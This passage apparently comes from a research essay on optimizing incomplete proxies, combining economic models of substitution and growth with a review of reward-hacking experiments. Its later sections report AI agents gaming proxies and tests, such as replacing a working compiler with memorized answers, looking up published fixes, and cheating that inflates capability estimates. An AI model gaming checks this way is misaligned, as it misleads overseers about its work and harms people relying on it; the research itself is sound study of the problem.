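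The switch can happen even without a policy if the dirty input depends on a resource that is running out. As oil becomes more expensive to extract, for example, the market for dirty technology shrinks and research moves to clean technology. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that this will help much with coal, which will not run short for a long time, or with deforestation.

They also calculate the best policy for two values of σ, 3 and 10, which they consider plausible for fossil and other fuels but do not estimate from data. With σ at 10, all research should switch to clean technology immediately, and clean inputs make up 90% of production within 30 years. With σ at 3, the result depends on how much people value the future. If people value the future nearly as much as the present, research should still switch immediately, but clean inputs take more than a century to reach 90%. If people discount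 the future by 1.5% a year, research switches only after about 50 years, and the temperature keeps rising for about 300 years, to a peak close to the 6°C of warming that the paper treats as a disaster.

Delay does more harm when substitution is easier. With σ at 10 and the lower discount rate, waiting ten years to introduce the policy is as bad as losing 8.5% of consumption in every period. During those ten years, researchers keep improving dirty technology that the economy will soon abandon, and clean technology falls further behind.

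## Whether growth makes up for the loss

Even if growth leaves y at zero, someone who began at (5, 5) may prefer (200, 0) if the extra x is worth more to them than the y they lost. This is consistent with the second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which guarantees a loss only while the budget stays fixed.

### The guarantee of a loss

The theorem's condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every number u, the set of states that resources permit and that people rate at u or higher is compact. A set is compact if it includes its own edge and does not extend without limit. This definition leaves out the lower bounds on attributes, so the set can include states in which an attribute is far below zero.

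By Theorem 2, Compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level u, a low enough lower bound on any omitted attribute brings true utility to u or below. The main half of the proof reuses the trade from the first theorem.

1. Among the possible states that people rate at u or higher, find the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness ensures that there is one.
2. From that state, lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. The optimizer can do this if the lower bound is low enough.
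3. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state rated at u or higher, so people must rate it below u.
4. As the optimizer approaches the highest possible proxy score, it passes the score found in step 1. From then on, people rate every state it reaches below u.

Neth gives an example in which Compactness fails. The budget is 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. For each unit moved from x to y, people lose 1 unit of utility and gain 2, so they want the optimizer to continue however low x falls.

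### How growth escapes the guarantee

Compactness can hold at every budget and still fail across all budgets together. For an example not taken from either paper, suppose true utility is x + y − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y). The last two terms hardly matter when both attributes are well above zero, but each doubles whenever its attribute falls by one unit. With a budget of 10, x + y cannot exceed 10, so pushing either attribute far enough below zero makes true utility arbitrarily low. Compactness therefore holds, as it does with a budget of 20 or 1,000.

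But if the budget can keep growing, the world can move from (5, 5) to (10, 10) to (20, 20) and so on without limit, improving at every step. The set of states that are good enough and possible at some budget is unbounded.

The table shows how this affects the guarantee. The world starts at (5, 5), where true utility is about 9.9, and the proxy counts only x.

| Lower bound of y | True utility at the corner with a budget of 10 | Growth factor that restores the starting level |
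|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.1 |
| −5 | −22 | 4.2 |
| −10 | −1,014 | 103 |

The theorem guarantees that for any budget, some lower bound is low enough to produce a disaster. A large enough budget can still make up for any given lower bound, so the outcome depends on whether growth enlarges the budget faster than new technology lowers the bound. Once the bound is well below zero, each further drop of one unit roughly doubles the growth people need.

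People may not recover even when the guarantee doesn't apply. Suppose true utility is only −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), without the first two terms. Compactness again holds at each budget but fails across all budgets taken together. True utility starts at about −0.06, but with y at zero it can't rise above −1, whatever the budget. Further increases in x soon add almost nothing, whereas in the first example they always add a worthwhile amount.

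### The break-even growth factor

How well more x makes up for less y depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which from here on refers to people's values and not to production. A standard formula for true utility with L equally weighted attributes is

U = (s₁^r + s₂^r + … + s_L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The break-even growth factor is the growth needed to return true utility under proxy optimization to its starting level. The derivation below, which is not from the papers, assumes a linear budget R, lower bounds of zero, σ above 1, and a world that starts at the best mix.

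1. At the start, each of the L attributes gets R/L, so true utility is L^(1/r) × R/L.
2. After growth, the optimizer divides a budget of gR equally among the J mentioned attributes and leaves the rest at zero. True utility is J^(1/r) × gR/J.
3. These are equal when g = (L/J)^(1/r − 1), which simplifies to g = (L/J)^(1/(σ−1)).

For example, with two attributes and σ = 2, true utility is (√x + √y)². This equals 20 at (5, 5) and 10g at (10g, 0), so the budget has to double to make up for the loss.

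| σ | One attribute in ten omitted | Half omitted | Nine in ten omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 1 or less | Never | Never | Never |

When σ is 1 or less, a single attribute at zero brings true utility to its lowest possible level, and no amount of the other attributes can raise it. When σ is just above 1, growth can in principle make up for the loss, but it may take a very long time. If half the attributes are missing and the economy grows by 3% a year, making up for the loss takes about 23 years when σ is 2 and about 235 years when σ is 1.1.

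If some attributes matter more than others, J/L in the formula becomes the share of the budget that the best mix would give to the mentioned attributes. This makes a large difference in cases like Christiano's, where the proxy counts reported safety and people want actual safety. If the best mix would give reported safety only 1% of the budget, the break-even growth factor is 100 when σ is 2 and 10,000 when σ is 1.5.

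The shape of the frontier also matters. The recommendation site's frontier is curved, so concentrating on two attributes yields a smaller total than spreading effort over four. If the site starts at 5 on every attribute, its limit has to double from 100 to 200 before the total returns to 20. The formula would miss this loss and give a factor of 1, because true utility on the site is a plain sum and σ is therefore infinite.

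### When some of y survives

The results for σ of 1 or less depend heavily on y reaching exactly zero. Often some of y remains, because it can't physically fall further or because people enforce a floor. The next table gives the break-even growth factor for the baseline example, which starts at (5, 5), under three versions of true utility.

| Minimum of y | (√x + √y)², σ = 2 | √(xy), σ = 1 | 2/(1/x + 1/y), σ = 0.5 |
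|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Never | Never |
| 0.1 | 1.74 | 25 | Never |
| 1 | 1.31 | 2.6 | Never |
| 2.6 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 6.76 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.8 |

When σ is 1, growth eventually makes up for the loss if any y remains, but a tenth as much y requires about ten times the growth. If y is 1, the optimizer reaches (10g − 1, 1), and √(10g − 1) equals the starting level of 5 when g is 2.6.

When σ is 0.5, true utility is always less than twice y. If y is 1, true utility stays below 2, compared with 5 at the start, even if x is in the billions. Growth can make up for the loss only if y stays above 2.5, half its original level. In general, with two equally weighted attributes that start out equal and σ below 1, y has to stay above 2^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. This threshold is 63% of the starting level when σ is 0.4, but less than 1% when σ is 0.88.

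This ceiling disappears if the floor on y rises with the budget. If a rule reserves 20% of the budget for y and σ is 0.5, true utility is 3.2g, and people break even once the budget has grown by 56%. If the rule reserves only 1%, they still break even, but only after 25-fold growth.

### Neth's alternative to Compactness

Neth has two objections to Compactness that apply even to a fixed budget. One is that it doesn't guarantee a loss, because the theorem also needs a low enough lower bound, which may not hold. In his example, true utility is x + y, the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. An optimizer that counts only x ends at about (4.25, 0). This is a loss for people who began at (3, 3) but a small gain for those who began at (2, 2).

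The other is the objection he also raises to revised proxies, that Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Every possible state is then at least as good as that limit, and the set of possible states is unbounded. True utility of √(xy), for example, cannot fall below 0, yet an optimizer that moves the world from (5, 5) to (10, 0) clearly fails, because it lowers utility from 5 to 0.

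Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Proxy optimization then never reaches a best possible state, because it drives every omitted attribute to its lower bound. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the current one. Proxy optimization then eventually makes people worse off than they are now.

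These conditions also assume less about people's values than Compactness does. Minimal Balance can be checked by knowing only which states are best, and Actual Balance by knowing only which are better or worse than today's. Neither requires a numerical scale for how good a state is.

In the two-attribute example, Actual Balance holds until the budget has grown by the break-even factor. It fails from that point on because (10g, 0) is at least as good as (5, 5). But if σ is 1 or less and y can fall to zero, Actual Balance holds at every budget.

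Neth illustrates Actual Balance with his university department, which he says would be worse off with insignificant papers "no matter how many papers we publish." This claim is stronger than Actual Balance, which covers only the number of papers the department can produce with its present resources. The claim covers any number, so it implies that quantity can never replace significance. That may be true of research, but it is a claim about σ, and growth tests it by increasing the number of papers the department can produce.

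Minimal Balance usually still holds after growth, because the best use of a larger budget still includes some y. Growth can even make it hold where it did not before, so a proxy that once did no harm can fail even though people's values haven't changed. Suppose true utility is log x + 0.01y, which, as before, favors y only after x reaches 100. With a budget of 10, a proxy that counts only x does no harm. With a budget of 1,000, the best state is (100, 900), but the optimizer still chooses (1,000, 0).

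### Measuring the loss

Neth also defines two measures of the loss from optimizing a proxy. Actual proxy loss is true utility today minus true utility under proxy optimization. Ideal proxy loss is the highest true utility that resources allow minus true utility under proxy optimization. With a fixed budget, both compare the optimizer's result with an outcome people could have had from the same resources. With a growing budget, actual proxy loss can be negative while ideal proxy loss is positive.

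The table uses √(xy) as true utility, with y at a minimum of 1. It compares each outcome with the starting level of 5 and with the best use of the larger budget.

| Growth factor | Best possible | Under the proxy | Actual loss | Ideal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.6 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 9.95 | −4.95 | 40.05 |
| 100 | 500 | 31.6 | −26.6 | 468.4 |

After tenfold growth, the actual loss has become a gain, and people are almost twice as well off as at the start. But they have only a fifth of what they could have had with the same growth, and after hundredfold growth they have about 6%. If σ is 2 and y is zero, the optimizer achieves half of the best possible result at every budget, so the ideal loss grows in proportion to the economy.

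The size of these losses depends on how one measures utility. In the formulas above, true utility doubles when every attribute doubles, but a different scale can rank all the states in the same order and count gains among rich people as tiny. For example, if σ is 2 and true utility is −1/(√x + √y)², the ideal loss shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005 as the budget grows tenfold. People would still be better off with an even mix, but someone using this scale could reasonably regard the remaining loss as minor. The break-even growth factor is the same on both scales because it depends only on the ranking of states.

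Neth uses the ideal loss to decide when people should stop relying on a proxy. Let c be the utility people would give up to find and pursue their true values. They should do so when c is no more than the ideal loss. Suppose σ is 2, the scale is the original one and c is 50. At the starting budget, the ideal loss is only 10, so people should keep the proxy. After tenfold growth, the ideal loss is 100, so they should replace the proxy if c is still 50. But by then they are also five times as well off as at the start, so they may see little reason to look for something better.

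Neither measure accounts for the growth that would have happened without the optimizer. Suppose the economy would have doubled anyway and kept an even mix, taking people to (10, 10). If true utility is √(xy) and y is 1, an optimizer has to enlarge the budget 10.1-fold to leave people equally well off. A 2.6-fold increase would only return them to their original utility. People who credit an AI system with making them richer may still be worse off, by their own values, than they would have been without it.

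### Nature and consumption

Environmental economists study a similar problem because incomes are rising in much of the world while ecosystems decline. *Discounting and Relative Prices* (Hoel and Sterner, 2006) models people who value both environmental quality and the consumption of everything else, with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, between them. If consumption keeps growing and the environment keeps deteriorating, true utility rises in the long run when σ is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the result depends on the rates of growth and decline and on how much each good matters. In that case, if the environment accounts for 10% of the total value and consumption grows by 2.5% a year, the environment would have to shrink by more than 22.5% a year for people to become worse off.

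Scarcity also raises the value of what remains. Hoel and Sterner show that the price people would pay for environmental quality, relative to other goods, rises each year by the difference between the growth rates of consumption and the environment, divided by σ. If the environment stays constant, consumption grows by 2.5% a year and σ is 0.5, that price rises by 5% a year. The environment's share of total value rises from 10% to 50% after 90 years and to 90% after 180.

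Hoel and Sterner tried values of σ from 0.5 to 1.5 but had no data for choosing among them. They remark that if σ is above 1, "we need hardly worry about the environment." That is too optimistic if the environment can disappear altogether. At a σ of 1.1, the economy would have to almost triple to make up for losing even a tenth of what people value.

### Estimates from willingness to pay

Most estimates of σ come from surveys that ask people what they would pay for an environmental improvement, such as cleaner water. In the standard formula, a 1% rise in income raises the amount people would pay by 1/σ percent. If people with 10% more income would pay about 5% more, σ is about 2.

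*Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods* (Drupp, 2016) collected 18 valuation studies, most of them surveys. The implied values of σ ranged from 0.86 for air quality in Italy to 7.14 for water quality in Costa Rica. Almost all were above 1, although nearly all the economists who modeled the problem had assumed values below 1.

In a much larger analysis, *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025) use 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies in 74 countries. They find that a 1% rise in income goes with a 0.59% rise in willingness to pay, which implies a σ of 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22). If an optimizer omitted half of what people value, the break-even growth factor would be 2.7 (1.8 to 6.2 across the interval).

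The uncertainty is wider than even that range. An earlier version of the analysis, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, put the rise in willingness to pay at about 0.8%, which implies a σ of 1.25 and a break-even growth factor of 16. The formula is so sensitive when σ is close to 1 that a modest revision of the estimate cut the growth needed to break even from 16-fold to less than threefold.

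The survey method may also overstate σ. Drupp reports the economist Felix Schläpfer's argument that the design of these surveys hides much of the effect of income on willingness to pay. Studies based on how people vote suggest that willingness to pay rises at least as fast as income, which would put σ at 1 or below.

### Why today's trade-offs may not last

If a σ of 1.7 held at every level of scarcity, economic growth could make up for the loss of all of nature, which is absurd because people can't survive without it. Suppose nature makes up 10% of the value of everything people enjoy, as it does at the start of Hoel and Sterner's simulation. By the formula, people could lose all of nature and be just as well off with 29% more of everything else. An economy growing by 2.5% a year would produce that in a little over ten years.

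The surveys can't support such a conclusion because they cover only limited changes from present conditions. Where a study offered several sizes of change, the 2025 analysis used the smallest. The resulting σ describes the trades people would make near today's levels, not at the minimum to which an optimizer drives omitted attributes.

There is some direct evidence that σ falls as things become scarce. *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods* (Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller, 2025) compared what people would pay to protect species with how abundant those species are. σ was between 1.96 and 2.27 for species in general, but 0.88 for critically endangered ones. If other attributes behave the same way, people will readily trade some of y for more x at first but become much less willing as y runs out. A σ measured while y is still abundant would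 then overstate how well growth compensates for the loss.

Drupp models this pattern by assuming that people need a minimum amount of ecosystem services, such as water and breathable air. He sets the minimum at 15% of current consumption and lets ecosystem services shrink by 0.52% a year while other consumption grows by 1.88%. With the average estimate from his 18 studies, σ starts at 2 and drops below 1 after 255 years. In the model, other goods add nothing to wellbeing below the minimum, so no amount of growth could make up for the shortage. The date is sensitive to the assumed minimum. At 20%, σ drops below 1 after 201 years, and at 10%, after 333.

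### Asking people to choose

*Complementarity Preferences* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026) measured σ more directly, in an experiment, and found a much lower figure. About 1,500 people in Germany each divided a sum of money between themselves and tree planting by the state forestry service 30 times, with different budgets and different prices for giving. Someone who gives everything when giving is cheap and nothing when it is expensive treats money and tree planting as close substitutes, while someone who keeps them in the same proportion at every price treats them as complements.

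The median σ was about 0.4, and results were similar for real-money and hypothetical choices. Under the formula for surviving amounts, if σ is 0.4, growth could not make up for losing more than about 37% of y.

This figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole natural world, because the choices concerned one kind of environmental good and some participants may have been following a fairness rule, such as always sending the trees as much as they kept. Still, the experiment avoids the main weakness of the surveys, which must infer σ by comparing people with different incomes.

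Some people treated money and trees as almost perfect substitutes, while others would hardly trade one for the other. The same growth could therefore leave some people better off and others worse off, even if everyone received the same amounts of x and y. Averaging their preferences hides these differences. In an illustration with incomes only 10% above the level of the environmental good, the average amount people would pay was 2.3 times what a person with average preferences would pay.

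Averaging σ across attributes is misleading too. Drupp quotes Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson's argument that the hardest attributes to replace come to dominate the total, because their share of the value keeps rising as they become scarcer. A proxy might omit nine attributes that growth can easily replace and one, such as pollination, that it can't, and the average σ of the ten would wrongly suggest that growth makes up for losing them all.

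Simple indexes often assume that a gain in one attribute can fully make up for a loss in another. The Ocean Health Index, for example, averages scores for ten goals such as clean waters and food provision, so a gain in one offsets an equal loss in another. But Drupp and colleagues report that more than 6,500 people in 12 countries chose between pairs of these goals, and their choices imply that one goal can substitute for another only to a limited extent. The recommendation site's true utility has the same form as the index, so it is an optimistic example of how well growth can compensate people.

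All these estimates concern nature, and they can't be carried over to honesty, privacy or people's influence over the future. For influence, whether growth makes up for the loss depends heavily on σ, which these estimates don't provide. Suppose people value their wealth and their share of influence equally, and their share falls to a hundredth of its present level. If σ is 2, their wealth must grow to 3.6 times its present level to make up for the loss. If σ is 1, it must grow to 100 times that level. If σ is 0.5, no increase in wealth is enough, so people would be worse off even if AI increased their absolute wealth, as Christiano says it probably will.

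## Experiments with more capable learning systems

The break-even calculations assume that the optimizer reaches the corner. Learning systems optimize imperfectly, so only experiments can show how close they get to it and whether more capable systems get closer.

### Effort, capability and resources

An experimenter can keep a proxy fixed and increase the optimizer's effort, capability, or resources. More effort means a longer search among the options it already has. With a budget of 10, it might get from (x, y) = (5, 5) to (8, 2) instead of (6, 4). More capability gives it new options, such as a way to cut y to 1 when the minimum used to be 2. More resources move the frontier from x + y = 10 to x + y = 20.

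Capability and resources both resemble economic growth, but effort does not. New technology adds options, and a bigger budget moves the frontier outward. An agent that gets a bigger neural network but still directs the same ten cars has gained capability rather than resources, although machine learning researchers often describe computing power as a resource.

The proxy score alone reveals little in any of these cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the best achievable proxy score never falls when an optimizer gets more room to change its behavior. An experiment therefore needs a separate measure of what people want.

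### Simulated roads, epidemics and patients

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) mainly varied how capable their agents were. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The agents worked in four simulations: directing self-driving cars among human drivers, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks, trained agents on each, and scored the results by the true objective. Their largest neural networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of their smallest, depending on the simulation.

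With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In one simulation of cars merging onto a highway from a ramp, the true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose because most cars were on the highway, but the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

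One of the COVID proxies comes closest to the omitted-attribute model. It counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, while few people were visibly ill. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but restrictions are hardest to defend in public at that point.

In four of the five harmful cases, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. This is a problem for "chill optimization," in which people stop the optimizer once things get worse, because they can't predict the drop from the behavior of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried three automatic detectors that compare a new agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one of five tasks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026)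 reports a similar threshold in language models, which began to cheat visibly on coding tasks only at a size where they could also reason about what the automatic grader would accept.

The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. One of them rewarded the Atari plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which helped them earn more points by passing checkpoints, even though the proxy did not count points.

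Effort and capability did not always have the same effect. Pan and colleagues list another Atari proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, among the harmless ones. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose and then fell.

None of these experiments gave the agent a bigger budget to divide. The closest one raised the rate of random COVID testing, which a richer city could afford to do. The agent's proxy score stayed about the same and true reward fell slightly. But the agent could use the tests only as information and could not trade them for political goodwill, so the experiment does not show what an optimizer does with resources that could go to either attribute.

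### Proxies that work until someone optimizes them

Most of these proxies were reasonable choices because they correlated with the true objective during ordinary behavior. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this fact to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and count a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

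Average speed meets this definition because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation doesn't show what happens when a car does. This is a measured example of the earlier point that a stronger optimizer breaks the correlation between attributes that usually rise together.

Laidlaw and colleagues varied how hard agents optimized the proxy by training some on the proxy alone and others with a penalty for straying from the situations the base policy usually visits. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better).

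| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In the glucose task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favors saving money on insulin. In Pan and colleagues' version, health was the proxy and cost was the true reward. Their larger networks used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In each of these similar simulations, the attribute the proxy neglected got worse.

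With the penalty, agents achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy is the one that leaves out political cost altogether. A single case can't establish a pattern, but one would expect this result, because staying close to normal behavior can limit the damage to an omitted attribute without giving the agent a reason to improve it.

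Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the agent has strayed from the situations the base policy visits. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 1. If χ² is 1, true reward has gained at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula allows a loss of 0.25.

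The guarantee applies only if the agent never enters a situation that the base policy never enters, but growth creates such situations. Records of how people ran a small economy contain no examples of running one ten times the size, so someone would have to keep updating the base policy as the economy grew.

### Optimizing against a learned judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimized for a reward model's score. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people. They had it compare up to 90,000 pairs of answers, and used the results to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and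 tracked the larger reward model's score, which they call the gold score.

They mostly varied effort. Their measure of it, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. They fitted one formula for each method of optimization:

- picking the best of N answers: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

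R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows so slowly that if the score peaked at 1,000 answers, erasing the gains would take about 50 billion. The gains are much easier to lose with reinforcement learning. In the second formula, they are gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance, and d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A developer who trained for three times as long as the best stopping point could therefore end up with a lower gold score than at the start.

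Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues also calculated that if developers replace the proxy during training, so that k proxies in turn each cover an equal part of the distance, the final score should be βd log k higher than with a single proxy. Going from one proxy to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. This fits the finding by Wolf and colleagues that the gains leveled off after three rounds.

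Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. The gap between proxy score and gold score was also almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner.

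One explanation is that a larger network in the traffic simulation could find a strategy that a smaller one missed, while both language models could already write answers that the proxy overrated. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can. In related experiments without a separate reward model, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on crude features such as answer length, so greater capability can also make a model less prone to a simple error.

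Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also consider how much feedback the proxy is trained on, which a richer society could buy more of. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization doesn't increase the true reward unless M rises too. They tested the dependence on M with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter judge, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

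The gain therefore grows very slowly as feedback is added. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a developer with 300,000 comparisons would need about 4.2 million, 14 times as many, to increase the gain by 10%. Comparisons also help only with attributes that the judges take into account. If none of the judges can see whether an answer harms a third person, more of their feedback won't add that attribute to the proxy.

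### Whether frontier models hack more

Language models now work as agents that write and run software, and researchers can check whether they do the task or just pass the test. Rogero reviewed this work for MIRI in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) and found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, with mixed results on whether they cheat more often.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models did much better on the hidden tests than weaker ones, but they still scored lower on them than on the visible tests.

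The most common cause of a large gap was a program whose parts did not fit together, and deliberate cheating was rare. Much of the improvement in stronger models may therefore reflect greater skill rather than less willingness to cheat. In terms of the omitted-attribute model, a weak programmer can satisfy the visible tests more easily without building a sound program, but as skill increases, building a sound program may become the easiest way to pass.

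Zhao and colleagues also varied effort by letting agents keep revising their programs against the same visible tests. The gap did not close, and among the worst runs it often widened. In one case, an agent had written a real compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then replaced it with a table of memorized answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

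The gap at the 90th percentile of runs also widened by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the finished program. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of tests. Similarly, as an economy grows, the number of things that could go wrong may grow faster than the number anyone measures.

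Other measurements point the opposite way. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports tests by Cursor, which sells AI coding tools and its own model. Models had to fix real bugs that programmers had already fixed, so a model with internet access could look up the answer. Jain compared scores on a standard version of the test and a strict version that blocked access to the old fixes. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed, with the effort setting in parentheses.

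| Model | Standard test | Strict test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.33 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.80 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.40 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the strict score by 6.0. The models did become better at fixing bugs, but about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared when they had to find the fix themselves. The GPT models show no such trend. More effort doesn't always widen the gap between the two scores. For Opus 4.8, the gap was 5.2 points at the lowest effort setting, 3.8 at the middle one and 9.1 at the highest.

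How much the larger gap harms people depends on the purpose of the work. Someone with a broken program may be glad if the agent finds a published fix, but the gap harms those who use the score to judge the model's ability. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem, for example, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and considered none of the estimates reliable.

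Yet some very capable models hardly cheat. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2%, and neither exploited a loophole. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases. Training is a likely reason for the difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites the 0.6% rate of DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1-Zero trained without the same reinforcement learning. According to Rogero, however, Thaman also found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

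How often a model cheats also depends on how easy the opportunity is to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed the solution to a word game in a computer's files, with six levels of difficulty in finding it. Two models read the solution every time when it was in plain view and never when it was any harder to find, and the other models also cheated less as the difficulty rose. A more capable model can reach better-hidden loopholes, even if it is no more inclined to look for them, and its attempts to exploit them are more likely to succeed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examined every run of some tasks by OpenAI's o3 and found many failed attempts, which a search of the high scores would have missed.

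*EvalSafetyGap* cautions against inferring a general effect of size from such comparisons, because models also differ in training, instructions and tasks. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests several reward designs at several model sizes, which separates the effects of reward and size. Larger models hacked less, and capability helped most when the proxy was already fairly good. But even the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with clean data and an improved reward, had a hacking rate of 11.9%. At that size, training with a reward that checked only the outcome still pushed results in the wrong direction.

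*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such mixed results. In its analysis, an agent of limited capability can improve on the status quo when given a flawed proxy, while a sufficiently capable one brings about disaster. Depending on the task, the models in these tests could be on either side of the capability level at which outcomes are best.

### An experiment that varies resources

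No published experiment appears to give an agent more resources to divide while holding an incomplete proxy fixed. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) comes near. It shows that agents close to running out of resources become cautious if they plan far ahead and reckless if they don't. But its agents differ in how close they are to running out, and their objective doesn't omit an attribute that competes for the same resources.

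The restaurant that Cross and colleagues describe would be a good setting for the missing experiment. An agent would manage a simulated restaurant under a proxy that counts only meals served, x. The omitted attribute, y, would be quiet for the neighbors, which costs money and does not increase the number of meals served. Each unit of money would buy one unit of either x or y, and the restaurant would start at (x, y) = (5, 5).

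The researchers would run the simulation with budgets of 10, 20, 100 and 1,000. They would have to enlarge the kitchen, the food supply and the number of customers in proportion, or the restaurant would run out of customers and the proxy would stop rising. The agent should keep working until its proxy score stops improving, so that a larger restaurant doesn't look better for y just because the agent needs longer to reorganize it.

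The theory makes a definite prediction for each version of the experiment.

| Version | y with a budget of 10 | y with a budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy counts x only | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed floor of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Floor at 20% of the budget | 2 | 200 |
| Agent controls only resources added later | 5 | 5 |
| Proxy stops rising when x reaches 20 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 980 |
| Proxy is log x + 0.01y | 0 | 900 |
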